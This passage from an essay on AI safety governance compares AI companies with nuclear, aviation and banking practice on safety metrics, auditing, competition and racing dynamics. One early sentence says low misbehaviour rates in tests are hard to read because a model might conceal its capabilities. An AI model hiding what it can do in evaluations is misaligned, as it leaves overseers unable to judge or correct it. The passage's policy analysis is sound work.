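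AI companies also lack a settled measure of safe operation. Nuclear operators count automatic shutdowns, airlines count deaths, and bank researchers measure losses on the worst days. A low rate of misbehaviour in a model's tests is harder to interpret, because the model might be concealing what it can do. But companies can already count how often staff answer a serious alert in time and how many experiments run without a monitor. Such counts can mislead. Boeing's record of completed safety training did, and shutdown counts did not reveal the corrosion at Davis-Besse. Even so, an imperfect measure of response times would have exposed the slow response at OpenAI in September.

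Rapid change in AI is a stronger objection to auditing models than to auditing a company's safety rules. Gomez and colleagues write that the computing power used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, so an audit of one model may be out of date before the board reads it. The rules about who can stop a training run, or who must answer an alert, change much more slowly. Auditors can check these rules yearly and keep rapid reviews for new models.

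Competition is the hardest objection to applying these precedents to AI companies. Most American utilities in 1979 had a territory to themselves, so they did not lose customers to a neighbour that skipped an inspection. Airlines do compete, but they still share safety data. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) therefore draws on aviation as well as nuclear power for its advice to AI industry groups. But a long pause in training could put an AI company months behind its rivals, whereas fixing a false terrain alarm does not set an airline back that far. Anthropic's recent postponement suggests that a leading developer can accept a delay of several weeks, but nobody has yet shown that one would accept a delay of a year.

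Better safety work could even lead competing companies to rush. Hatz describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues, combining features of arms races and patent races, in which investment in safety can increase the overall danger because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. The danger is especially high when competitors are closely matched. An AI company that hires a risk officer and then shortens its testing because it feels safer would repeat the mistake that some sociologists believe banks made with derivatives.
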